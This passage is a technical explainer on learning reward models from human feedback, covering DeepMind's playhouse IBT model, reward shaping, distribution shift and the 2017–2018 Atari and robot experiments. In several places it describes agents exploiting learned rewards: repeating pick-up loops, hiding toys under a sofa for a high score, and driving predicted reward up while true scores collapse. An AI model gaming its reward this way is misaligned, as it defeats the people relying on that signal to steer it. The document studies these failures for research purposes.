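For the span that ends with the agent picking up the duck, the network's probability that the later moment is better is $\sigma(1.2)=0.77$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.77=0.263$. The next span contains a negative mark, so the loss uses the earlier utility minus the later one. The difference is $1.2-0.5=0.7$, which gives a probability of 0.67 that the earlier moment is better and a loss of 0.403. The network has ranked both pairs correctly, but training still widens the gaps, with a stronger effect on the second pair because its probability is further from 1. If the network had raised the utility by 0.7 on entering the wrong room, the loss would have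 been 1.103.

The five moments in the table form ten pairs, and the procedure uses five of them. Four are the neighbouring pairs shown above. The fifth runs from the wrong room to the shelf and contains two positive marks, with a gap of 2.1 and a loss of 0.116. The procedure leaves out the other five pairs, including the start and the finish, because they contain marks of both signs. The network still gives the finished task a higher utility than the start, although it was not trained on that pair directly.

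During the agent's training, each step pays

$$r_t=U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ stands for the episode up to step $t$. If each row of the table were one step, the rewards would be +1.2, −0.7, +0.6 and +1.5. They add up to 2.6, the final utility minus the initial one, because the intermediate values cancel. (Discounting later rewards, as the team also did, complicates this sum.)

Giving the agent the utility itself as reward at every step would be a mistake, because an agent that stood still with the duck in its hand would collect 1.2 again and again. If the reward is instead the change in utility between steps, the agent collects 1.2 once and nothing for waiting. If dropping the duck brought the utility back to 0, picking it up again would only recover what the agent had lost, so the agent could not gain from the kind of loop that caused problems in the early systems that treated praise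 as reward. But the network computes utility from the whole history, and the losses don't guarantee that putting the duck back restores the old value. If raters tend to reward the pick-up and ignore the put-down, the agent could still gain reward by repeating the two.

A larger rise in utility can mean that raters agreed more often about an event, even if they thought it no more important. In the table, the utility rises by 1.5 for putting the duck on the shelf and by 0.6 for entering the bedroom, but this doesn't show that raters thought the first mattered more than twice as much, because their marks record only a direction and not an amount. Suppose that raters mark some event positively in 80 cases out of 100 and negatively in the other 20. The loss for spans around that event is lowest when $\sigma(U_2-U_1)=0.8$, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. With 95 positive marks out of 100, the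 best gap is 2.94. If raters agreed every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and other parts of the training would have to limit it. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 reward models for robots, that the values of any utility learned from preferences are meaningful only as an ordering of items like those in the training comparisons.

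### The reward network

The reward network has the same structure as the playhouse agent, with one extra output. At each step, it receives a 96-by-72-pixel image from the agent's point of view. A ResNet, a standard type of image-processing network, converts the image into a grid of 24 by 18 cells, each described by 512 numbers. The reward network receives the text as word fragments from a vocabulary of 4,000 and learns a list of numbers for each fragment.

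A multimodal Transformer combines the two. It uses learned weights to share information between elements of the input, so the representation of "orange duck" can draw on the image cells where something orange appears. The Transformer passes its output to an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then turns the LSTM's output into a single number, $U$. The agent in this standard configuration has 71 million parameters, and the extra output adds a few more.

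The memory is necessary because one image rarely shows how the task is going. The network could also easily lose the instruction, since the person speaks for only a few seconds, so the system repeats the latest instruction at every step until the person says something new.

People gave about four instructions per episode in the human recordings used to train the cloned agent, so an episode doesn't end when the duck is on the shelf. If the person then asks for a tower of blocks and the agent begins well, the next positive marks raise the utility further. The utility is therefore more like a running tally of good and bad events than a percentage of the task completed, and no particular value means the task is done.

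### What the network learns besides the marks

Abramson's team initialised the reward network with the parameters of an agent that had already learned to imitate people, rather than with random ones. The dataset behind that kind of agent, from *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, holds nearly three years of play between pairs of people. A network that can already follow an instruction such as "take the tissue roll to the bath tub" has a good start on learning to recognise when somebody else is following it.

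The network then trained on three losses with equal weight. One was the IBT loss. Another was behavioural cloning, for which the team gave the reward network the agent's action outputs as well and trained it to predict what human players did next:

$$L^{\text{BC}}=-\frac1B\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t}\ln\pi(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t}).$$

Here $B$ is the number of episodes in a batch, $o_{n,\le t}$ is everything the player in episode $n$ had observed by step $t$, and $\pi$ is the probability the network assigns to the player's actual action $a_{n,t}$.

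The remaining loss trains the network to tell whether an image and an instruction belong together. An additional output $D$ estimates the probability that they come from the same episode. For each true pair of image $o^V$ and language $o^L$, the program makes a false one by taking the language from another episode $m$ in the batch:

$$L^{\text{match}}=-\frac1B\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_t\Big[\ln D(o^V_{n,t},o^L_{n,t})+\ln\big(1-D(o^V_{n,t},o^L_{m,t})\big)\Big].$$

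This task needs no raters. If the instruction is "Lift a red robot", the player will probably soon have something red in the middle of the screen, and the network can use that to recognise true pairs. To do so it has to connect words with objects.

The team had already run into the problem that this loss is meant to reduce. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), it trained a network to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of the agent and used the result as the agent's reward. Such a network can tell the recordings apart by irrelevant details. In the researchers' example, it memorises that one human recording contained a patch of a particular shade of pink, regardless of what the person was doing. They used language matching and random distortions of the images to push the network toward things that people would also consider relevant. An IBT network with five million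 marks could similarly memorise coincidences.

Abramson and colleagues report that the reward model benefited from both additional losses, but they don't say by how much. Demonstrations shaped both the reward model's initial parameters and its continued training, so the playhouse results cannot show how good a reward model trained only on marks would have been. If nobody can demonstrate a task, an expert who can judge it could still supply marks for an IBT loss, but not recordings for the cloning loss.

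### Swapping instructions and answers

A network could fit many of the marks without using the instruction. People who are asked to pick up an object usually pick up the right one, so a network that raises the utility whenever any object leaves the floor will agree with most raters. It will also reward an agent for picking up the wrong object.

To prevent this, Abramson and colleagues created artificial failures. For each episode, with probability 0.33, the training program made a negative example by replacing either the person's instruction with one from another episode in the batch, or something the agent said with another utterance from the batch. The video stayed the same.

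An example with one video and two instructions shows the effect on the loss. In the original, the person asks for the orange duck, the agent picks it up, and the span has a positive mark. In the copy, the person asks how many chairs there are. The paper doesn't specify how such a copy is marked, so suppose that the positive mark becomes negative. Because the pixels are identical, a network that ignores the words must compute the same gap for both versions. Any gap that lowers the loss on one version raises it by more on the other, so the best gap is 0, with an average loss of 0.693. A network that reads the words can use +1.2 for the original and −1.2 for the copy, which reduces the average loss to 0.263.

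With two originals for every swapped copy, training pushes the network less strongly to use the instruction. A network that ignores the words can output a gap of +0.69, for an average loss of 0.637, and would still reward almost any pick-up. Using the instruction still gives a clearly lower loss, but how much of it the network learns to use depends on how difficult the swaps are.

Most random swaps are easy to detect. A network can tell fetching a duck from counting chairs without learning the difference between "on the shelf" and "under the shelf". A swap can also label a success as a failure, for example if the duck is orange and the new instruction is to lift something orange, though the team says that a swap "almost always" made the behaviour inconsistent with the instruction. Liang and colleagues point out that changing the instruction teaches a model to recognise the task as a whole,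 whereas when an object ends up in the wrong place, the agent has failed the original instruction because one relation in the scene is different. The playhouse raters did mark such errors, so the IBT model also had real examples to learn from.

Builders of robot reward models use swaps in several versions. Lee and colleagues have a vision-language model write the new instructions for their successful videos, then use such a model again to discard examples whose text doesn't fit the video or whose score doesn't fit the grading rules. This can produce near misses that random swapping would rarely find. *RynnValue* (2026) replaces the instruction in 10% of its training samples and teaches the model to answer in words that the instruction doesn't match and the task hasn't succeeded. *ReWiND* (2025) pairs an instruction $z$ with an unrelated video and trains the score $R$ toward zero:

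$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(o_{1:t},z)-t/T\big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},z)^2.$$

In the first part of this formula, *ReWiND* takes the share of a matching video that has elapsed, $t/T$, as the correct progress, so the target rises steadily. This is reasonable for a smooth demonstration, but the target would also rise while the agent carried the duck into the wrong room. *ReWiND* also trains on rewound videos so that the score can fall. As Liang and colleagues note, however, a real setback such as dropping an object happens forwards in time. Negative marks label these setbacks.

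Training on mismatches doesn't seem to be universal yet, or else it often fails. *ProgressCompass* (2026) includes a small test in which some videos are paired with an instruction from an unrelated domain, so the correct progress is zero throughout. On a scale of 0 to 100, three existing models, ProgressLM, TOPReward and Robo-Dopamine, were off by 25, 33 and 49 points on average. Another, VLAC, had an average error of 0.0, but it also gave −63.8 at the end of tasks performed under the correct instruction, so it almost certainly wasn't detecting the mismatch. The paper's own model made no errors on these videos. Its developers built the test, which has only 15 videos across three types of mismatch, so the other models' failures are more informative than the ranking.

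### Predicting the marks themselves

Abramson's team also tried a more direct way to learn from marks, which was to train a network to predict where a rater would click. They replaced the utility output with one that gave three probabilities at each step, for a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark. The model was autoregressive, meaning that it also took the previous mark as input. During training this was the rater's actual mark, and during use it was the model's own last output. The agent's reward was +1, −1 or 0, drawn at random according to the model's probabilities.

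The rest of the network, the additional losses and the swaps were the same as for the IBT model. An agent trained on the predicted marks did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than one trained on the IBT score, both on a scripted task of placing one object next to another and in scenarios that people graded. The team calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't explain the difference.

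Timing probably explains part of this. With 14 marks among 1,125 moments, a network that always predicts "no mark" is right almost 99% of the time. If a network instead predicts a mark half a second before the rater clicked, it makes two errors, a false mark and a missed one. This half-second difference barely affects the IBT loss, because a pair of moments five seconds before and five seconds after the click gets the same label either way.

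The predicted marks may also make a worse reward. Random draws add noise, so the same action can earn +1 on one attempt and nothing on the next. The rewards also aren't differences in a running score, so a second pick-up can earn a reward even if it only regains lost progress. The model could learn from its previous outputs that a repeated pick-up deserves no mark, but its training loss doesn't require gains and losses to cancel out. Using the most probable mark instead of a random draw would show how much of the gap was due to noise, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

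The same three labels are common in models that check written reasoning. Lambert describes process reward models that classify each step of a solution as correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1). These models avoid the timing problem because a line break or special symbol marks the end of each step, so the model only has to classify the step. He cautions that the labels apply to the step itself and don't necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path.

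Robotics researchers have also avoided the timing problem by comparing two moments directly. *Large Reward Models* (2026) trains a vision-language model to describe briefly what has physically changed between an earlier and a later image, then output +1, −1 or 0. The output looks like a predicted mark, but it indicates whether the situation improved between the two moments, which is also the basis of the IBT loss. The General Reward Model of Robo-Dopamine, which Liang and colleagues use as their example of a comparator, returns a number between −1 and 1 for each change, and its users chain these numbers into a progress score. The IBT model instead scores each moment separately and subtracts the scores to get the change. This guarantees that the changes along a path add up to the difference between the scores at its ends, which separate judgements of pairs need not do.

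### How the trained model scores actions and answers

Abramson and colleagues illustrate the model with episodes that were not used to train it. In one, a person asks for a row of yellow fruits. The reward rises when the agent picks up a yellow fruit and again when it places the fruit on the floor, and falls when the agent grabs a red one. Human raters had marked the same moments as progress or setbacks, in agreement with the model. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the model agrees with raters on new episodes.

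The team also tested the model on speech. They took an episode in which the agent had answered a question correctly, replaced the answer with various others and ran the reward model on each version. The room, the question and the agent's movements were identical each time, so any change in the reward had to come from the answer. The model gave correct answers a positive reward and wrong answers a negative one, with incoherent answers scoring lower than plausible wrong ones.

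The raters' instructions don't explain this last result, since a wrong answer and an irrelevant one both get a single negative mark. The distinction could come from the network's uncertainty. If someone asks what colour the chair is, "red" is correct in many episodes, so a network without a clear view of the chair should give it some chance of being correct, while "three beds" is never correct. Suppose that, given the network's inputs, the plausible answer has a 30% chance of earning a positive mark and the incoherent answer has a 2% chance. The IBT loss is then lowest with a step of −0.85 for the plausible answer and −3.89 for the incoherent one. The swapped utterances would strengthen the effect, because they provide many examples of answers unrelated to the question.

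On this explanation, the size of the penalty reflects the network's confidence that an answer is wrong, which may give an agent trained on it an incentive to guess. If a correct answer earned +1 and a plausible mistake −0.5, guessing would be better than saying nothing whenever the agent had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The agent could do better by going to look at the chair, if training gave it enough practice at looking before answering.

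## What theory says a learned score can and cannot determine

The marks used to train an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model determine how utility changes within an episode, but not its overall level. The unknown level does no harm, because the agent's reward is itself a change in utility, but the sizes of the changes are more of a problem.

### What the marks leave open

Suppose raters could mark unlimited recordings of everything that might happen from one starting point. The possible courses of events form a tree that forks wherever the agent could act differently. IBT training compares only moments on the same path through the tree. But if it gets the change in utility right along every branch, it also gets the difference between any two branches right, because both can be measured from the last point they share. The scores then rank two attempts at the same request even though no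 rater compared them.

Episodes that start in different rooms with different requests belong to separate trees. No marks connect these trees, so any comparison between them depends on how the network generalises. DeepMind's training method helps a little. For each practice run, Abramson and colleagues recreated the starting layout of a recorded episode and replayed the person's words, so the agent explored new branches of trees that people had already started.

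A positive label gives only the direction of a change in score, and a stretch with three positive marks gets the same label as a stretch with one. The size of the change comes from the logistic formula and how often raters disagree. If raters mark a step positively in 80% of cases, the best-fitting rise is $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. For a stretch of three such steps with independent marks, the probability is 0.512 that all three marks are positive and 0.008 that all three are negative. The procedure skips stretches with mixed marks, so the best-fitting rise is $\ln(0.512/0.008)=4.16$, exactly three times the rise for one step.

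The scores add up only because of the independence assumption. If some raters approve of everything and others of nothing, raters split 80 to 20 on the longer stretch as well as on each of its steps. Matching the split on each step requires a rise of 1.39 per step, but the whole stretch should then rise by only 1.39 in total. No set of utilities satisfies both requirements, so training produces a compromise.

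Even when the assumption holds, a request with three steps to mark earns more reward than a question that needs only one correct answer, although people may care equally about both. The longer request therefore has more influence when a single policy is trained on both, though the best behaviour for each request by itself stays the same.

When raters agree almost unanimously, their marks also give a poor estimate of the score's size. Sun and colleagues show that a small error in a predicted probability causes a large error in the score when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Moving from 50% to 51% changes the gap in utility by 0.04, but moving from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70. They conclude that comparisons should be between items of fairly similar value. Almost every rater approves of picking up the right duck, so the marks give a poor estimate of how much higher it should score.

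Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for text only needs to rank answers correctly, since the aim is to pick the best one. An agent whose actions have uncertain results also needs to know how far apart the scores are. Suppose a robot can leave the duck on a low table for a guaranteed utility of 1.1, or try for the shelf, with an even chance of reaching 2.6 or dropping the duck and ending at 0. Trying for the shelf is worth 1.3 on average, so the robot should try. If the shelf were worth 2.0 instead, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but trying would be worth 1.0 on average and the robot should choose the table.

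Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much different kinds of data can reveal about a reward, given unlimited amounts of each. They ask which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged, since no learner can detect those changes. They find that raters who make mistakes can be more informative than perfect ones, who reveal only the order of the options. If raters err more often when two options are close in value, in exactly the way the logistic formula assumes, the frequency of their errors also reveals how far apart those values are. Comparisons of arbitrary stretches of behaviour then determine the reward of every step that can occur. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. Their theorems don't cover IBT marks, which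 compare only earlier and later moments of the same episode.

Demonstrations leave much more undetermined. If an expert always acts optimally, any reward that makes the same actions optimal fits the recordings. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies this set of rewards, known as the feasible set. The choice among them makes little difference in the environment where the expert worked, because the expert's actions are optimal under all of them. In a new environment, different rewards from the set can make different actions optimal. For example, a person who always walks to the bedroom through the hall might want to reach the bedroom or might like the hall, and these explanations can predict different routes once the bedroom has a second door.

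Some methods optimistically pick any member of the feasible set, while others plan for the worst member. Training a network to learn one reward from demonstrations amounts to the optimistic choice. Lazzati and Metelli prefer an average over a bounded part of the set. They also show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, which seems neutral, favours some policies over others even before any expert behaviour is observed.

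### What the agent adds up

Without a discount, the step rewards of an episode with $T$ steps add up to $U_T-U_0$. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this change as the quantity to optimise. The team trained its agents with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.96, however, and then the sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(U_{t+1}-U_t)=-U_0+\gamma^{T-1}U_T+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}U_t.$$

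The last term grows with the time spent at high utility, and early moments count most. The agent therefore gains by reaching high utility quickly and keeping it.

A discount factor of 0.96 is steep for a five-minute episode. A reward 17 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. If the agent took 3.75 steps per second, the rate at which its cloned predecessor received observations, 17 steps would last about four and a half seconds, and a reward half a minute away would count about 1% as much as an immediate one.

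With discounting, the agent also benefits from temporary increases in utility. If utility rises by 1 and falls back 17 steps later, the agent gains half a point, whereas the undiscounted total would be zero. Repeating the cycle is still worse than keeping the original increase, which is worth the full point.

The step reward closely resembles a standard technique called potential-based shaping. A designer who already has a reward adds a term

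$$F_t=\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the situation $s$. A robot might earn 1 for putting the duck on the shelf, with a potential that grows as the duck gets closer. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this term never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is that the extra rewards add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. In a very long task the first part shrinks to nothing, and the agent has no control over the second, which depends only on where it started.

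The playhouse reward lacks the $\gamma$ in front of the later utility, and the whole objective lies in that difference. A little algebra gives

$$U_{t+1}-U_t=\big[\gamma U_{t+1}-U_t\big]+(1-\gamma)U_{t+1}.$$

The part in brackets is a shaping term. Far from the end of an episode, the agent therefore has the same incentives as one that receives 4% of its current utility at every step. If the team had included the missing $\gamma$, every behaviour would have earned nearly the same total, leaving the agent nothing to learn.

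An agent that collects utility at every step still does better by putting the duck on the shelf than by standing still with it in hand, unless utility has to fall on the way to the shelf and the discount shrinks the later gain too much to make up for that loss. Waiting at a utility of 1.2 is worth at most 1.2 in total, while a duck already on the shelf is worth 2.6.

In shaping, a bad potential slows learning but does not change the goal, because the designer's reward still defines success. The playhouse agent's only task reward was its learned utility, so errors in that utility change the goal itself, and the 1999 theorem does not apply. The theorem would apply if designers rewarded the agent using a reliable check for success and added the learned utility as a potential, but people train reward models mostly for tasks that have no such check.

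### What a mark might mean

The usual model of preferences, which Skalse and colleagues also analyse, assumes that raters compare two stretches of behaviour by their partial return, the sum of the rewards within each stretch. Raters could instead be judging regret, meaning how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available at the time.

A robot that dawdles beside the shelf before putting the duck on it has a higher partial return than one that starts at the far end of the house and heads straight for the duck, because it finished the task. The second robot has lower regret because it wasted no time. DeepMind's guidelines include some of both measures, since "closer to completing the instruction" describes a result, as partial return does, and "a clear mistake" describes a choice, as regret does.

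The distinction matters because the IBT model adds marks together. Suppose raters approve of any sensible move, and each approval raises utility by 1.39. A long route with five sensible moves ends at 6.9, and a short route with two ends at 2.8. A rater attentive to regret would mark the turn onto the long route as a mistake, but that mark subtracts only 1.39, which leaves the long route at 5.5. Without a discount, the agent should therefore take the long route. Discounting counteracts this only if the extra moves take long enough.

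Necessary detours have the opposite problem. Suppose the bedroom is locked and the key is in the kitchen. An agent that leaves the bedroom door to fetch the key has zero regret, because there is no better option. But a rater who judges by visible distance, or who applies the guideline against wandering into other rooms, will mark the move as a setback.

Abramson and colleagues worry that such marks make agents short-sighted. By itself, one misplaced setback need not do so. Say that walking away lowers utility by 1 and that delivering the duck later raises it by 4, while staying to tidy up near the door earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Without a discount the detour wins by 3 to 1. With a discount and a delivery $n$ steps later, the detour is worth

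$$-1+4\gamma^n,$$

which exceeds 1 only while $\gamma^n$ is above one half. At 0.96 that means fewer than 17 steps, so at 3.75 steps per second the agent should give up on any key that takes more than about four and a half seconds to put to use. (If the rater had marked nothing when the agent left, it would have had about nine seconds.) Training settings can thus make an agent short-sighted even when raters are careful.

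As a remedy, Abramson and colleagues propose collecting judgements of long interactions, in which the rater can see that the trip to the kitchen helped. They expect this feedback to be scarce. A single judgement of each of their 364,690 episodes would have given the network about a fourteenth as many labels as the marks did, without showing which moment deserved the credit. Sparse rewards are also hard for an agent to learn from, which is why designers often replace them with denser ones, as *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* notes. The discount factor would also have to change, because at 0.96 a judgement made half a minute after the decisive action has only 1% of its strength at that action.

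### Accurate on judged behaviour, wrong for the trained agent

A reward model can match raters' judgements on almost everything they saw and still produce an agent that performs very badly when trained on it. In an invented example, a robot has three ways to deal with toys on the floor, and the learned score is exactly right except on one rare action.

| Action | Share of judged behaviour | True value | Learned score |
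|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the toys in the box | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Does nothing | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes the toys under the sofa | 0.1% | −1 | 2 |

The average error on judged behaviour is $0.001\times 3=0.003$, which would be an excellent result in any test on held-out recordings. But a robot that maximises the score always pushes the toys under the sofa, and loses 2 compared with the best action. If the third action were ten times rarer, the measured error would fall to 0.0003, but the loss would still be 2.

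Two inequalities show what is missing. Write $\hat r$ for the learned score and $r$ for the true value, with $\mu$ for the judged behaviour, $\hat\pi$ for the policy that maximises $\hat r$ and $\pi^*$ for the truly best policy. Then

$$\text{loss}\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|\hat r-r|+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|\hat r-r|,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat r-r|\le \max_x\frac{\pi(x)}{\mu(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}|\hat r-r|.$$

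The loss depends on the reward model's errors on behaviour that the best policy and the trained policy produce, but the raters' data measure its errors on recorded behaviour. The ratio $\pi/\mu$ limits how much larger the first error can be than the second. For the robot it is 1,000, so a measured error of 0.003 could mean an error of 3. A low measured error guarantees a small loss if it is small even compared with how often the rarest behaviour the agent could adopt appears in the recordings. But in an open-ended environment, most possible behaviour never appears in the recordings, so the ratio is infinite.

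Chance alone can produce an error of this kind. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct a problem with three options, where the best option makes up more than half of the data and a bad one hardly appears. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an option worth 1 less than its rival still wins 27% of comparisons. If the bad option wins the only comparison it appears in, the learner has no other evidence about it. They prove that several popular methods then lose more than 0.15, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, with probability at least about 10%. Collecting more data doesn't help if the bad option remains that rare.

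The same chance can work against a good option. If a rarely judged good choice happens to lose, training suppresses it, even in a model that had been making that choice all along. (These proofs concern methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.)

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023) shows that policies built on an explicit reward can fail in a similar way. In its example, the policy based on the best-fitting reward loses more than 0.1 on average because the value of one action is estimated from a single comparison. The error of a pessimistic version, which scores uncertain options near the bottom of their plausible range, shrinks to zero. The toy-hiding robot would need this caution about an action that raters had hardly seen. However, an agent that is pessimistic about everything unfamiliar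 will also pass over good solutions that no rater has seen.

More data of the same kind does not always help when a reward model has learned the wrong cue. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that such mistakes get worse when irrelevant features happen to accompany good behaviour, when preferences are noisy, and when observations are incomplete. Policies optimised on the resulting rewards moved away from the behaviour in the training data and got high learned scores but low true ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the behaviour that raters judged and how well it does so on the optimised policy's behaviour. Measuring this gap requires judgements of the optimised policy, so a test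 on old recordings cannot reveal it.

One correction is to give more weight to the old judgements that most resemble what the agent does now. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model in this way as the policy changes, and reports significant improvements in summarisation and chatbot training. The method requires the probability that the original policy would produce each judged answer, and it cannot correct for new behaviour that the old judgements don't cover.

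Another precaution is to keep the agent close to behaviour that people have judged or demonstrated. DeepMind's agent kept cloning human players throughout training, which limited how far it could stray. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that staying close to the starting model is not enough, because the starting model may already use the harmful option. And when a task has only judgements, there are no demonstrations to clone, so this precaution is weakest on the tasks where the method could be most useful.

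### When a score could carry over to a new task

Leike and colleagues want a reward model to be accurate in situations the agent has never visited. On a new task, the model must also be accurate for an unfamiliar objective.

No general guarantee exists. If two environments allow very different situations, Skalse and colleagues observe, a reward learned in the first will depend in the second mostly on the learner's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to extend patterns one way and not another. They prove that smaller differences can be just as damaging. For many kinds of data, wherever the same action has different consequences in the new environment, the learned reward could take any value and still fit everything observed in the old one. (This result applies to rewards that depend on the outcome of an action as well as the action itself.)

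The choice of training method can make a learned reward more likely to work in new settings. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a task in which a point has to move to the centre of a plane, with four paths as demonstrations. A standard method learned high rewards close to those paths and little useful signal elsewhere, so an agent starting in a corner without demonstrations had little to guide it. Szot and colleagues instead adjusted the reward until a policy trained on it reproduced the demonstrations. That policy explored during training, so the reward had to give guidance away from the paths too. On two simulated robot-control tasks, this more than doubled the success rate in difficult new settings. Those settings had different starts and goals, but the kind of task stayed the same.

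A score can carry over to a different task only if the objective and the behaviour both recombine parts that appeared in training. A model trained on judgements of "put the duck on the shelf" and "put the ball in the box" has some basis for scoring "put the duck in the box". If no judged episode contained folding, the model has no basis for scoring "fold the towel" unless pretraining taught it what folding looks like.

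Even when the parts are familiar, the network still has to combine them by the rule that raters would use. Suppose raters have judged three of the four combinations below.

| Instruction | Duck goes onto the shelf | Duck comes off the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the duck on the shelf" | +1 | −1 |
| "Take the duck off the shelf" | not judged | +1 |

A network that adds a score for the instruction to a score for the event can fit all three judgements exactly. It must then give the missing combination $1+1-(-1)=+3$, its highest score, for doing the opposite of what the person asked. A network that multiplies the two scores fits the judgements equally well and gives −1, which is correct. We cannot tell from the three judgements which network is right, even though every word and movement in the missing combination is familiar. Swapping instructions during training makes the additive rule less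 likely, because it forces the network to score the same event differently under different requests. Checking whether the network has learned the right rule for a particular new task still requires fresh judgements of that task.

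## Experiments in simulated worlds

In a simulator, researchers can hide a game's score from the agent, train the agent on people's judgements, and then use the score to measure what it has learned. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They also changed the robot tasks to keep running after the robot falls over, because the standard versions end the episode there, and an agent can learn from that alone that falling matters.

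### Comparing short clips

The raters compared clips, but an agent needs a reward at every step. The network therefore outputs a reward $\hat r$ for each observation $o$ and action $a$, and training adds these up over each clip before applying the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\hat P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)\Big).$$

A rater's answer constrains only each clip's total reward, so the network still has to work out which frames made the difference. This problem is milder with clips of one or two seconds than with the whole-episode scores that El Asri and colleagues used. To allow for careless answers, the team also built into the formula an assumption that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Without it, a single slip about two very different clips would count as almost impossible and could distort the fit.

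To distinguish raters' mistakes from failures of the method, the team repeated the experiments with the rater replaced by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched agents that had learned from the true reward. A person's comparisons were usually between half as useful as the program's and equally useful. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credits behaviour that tends to lead to reward later.

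On one robot task, called Ant, people clearly beat the program. Their instructions had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and this turned out to be a useful hint. Part of the credit therefore belongs to whoever wrote the instructions. (Each of the human results comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.)

The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback outscored one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. An agent that steers at random rarely overtakes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from, but raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

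The researchers taught the backflip and two other behaviours by comparing clips themselves. These behaviours had no score to hide from the agent. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it. Neither network trained on demonstrations, so these are judged-only tasks in the strict sense. An untrained agent can also produce clips worth judging on these tasks. For example, a Hopper that falls over at random presumably tips backwards sometimes, and a judge can prefer those clips.

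The method was also cheap. The team estimated that the labour for 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost $25. The labour would cost far more with a specialist as the rater.

### Games that judgements alone could not start

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tested the same kind of reward model on nine Atari games, including three they chose because random play makes almost no progress in them. In two of those three, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained with comparisons alone made no progress because the raters saw no behavior to encourage.

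The remedy was to start from demonstrations. An expert played the game, and the agent learned to copy the expert before the comparisons began. There were up to 6,800 comparisons. The demonstrations also stayed in the agent's training data throughout training. In some runs, a program generated extra comparisons by pairing clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and always labeling the expert's clip as better.

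Just a fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly, and demonstrations roughly halved the human time needed to reach a given level. Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in most of the games. In Private Eye, however, the comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the program also used the demonstrations to generate labels. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance because the expert wasn't very good, though the agents outplayed people with or without them.

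Most of these runs used a program as the rater. With contractors as raters, the results were better in one game, similar in most, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers had told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but they still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. They seem to have been trying to reward progress, but this led agents to get stuck repeating fruitless movements in what the researchers call "reward pits".

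Together with the 2017 Enduro result, where rewarding progress helped, this result gives mixed evidence that people can recognise progress before the goal is in sight. In Enduro, the task is to pass cars, and getting closer to that goal is real progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, a direction that looks promising can lead to a dead end, and raters cannot tell this from less than two seconds of play.

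### When the judging stops

Both projects also tried training agents with a reward model that no longer received new judgements. In the 2017 version, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, and agents did poorly on both the robot tasks and Atari games, with the endless volleys in Pong as the best-known example. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback ends, so the network has to guess the reward in situations that nobody has judged. Training then steers the agent towards situations where the guess is too high.

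The 2018 experiment is more informative because its reward model was good. Ibarz's team took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had learned while the reward model was still being trained, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward climbed during training while the true score collapsed. The frozen model had presumably learned to penalise the first agent's mistakes but not the different ones the second agent made.

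While raters were still judging clips, the team saw only temporary dips of this kind, because a new trick soon appeared in the clips and raters marked it down. That is reassuring for a game, but less so for a robot or a computer network, where the agent would already have used the trick before raters corrected it.

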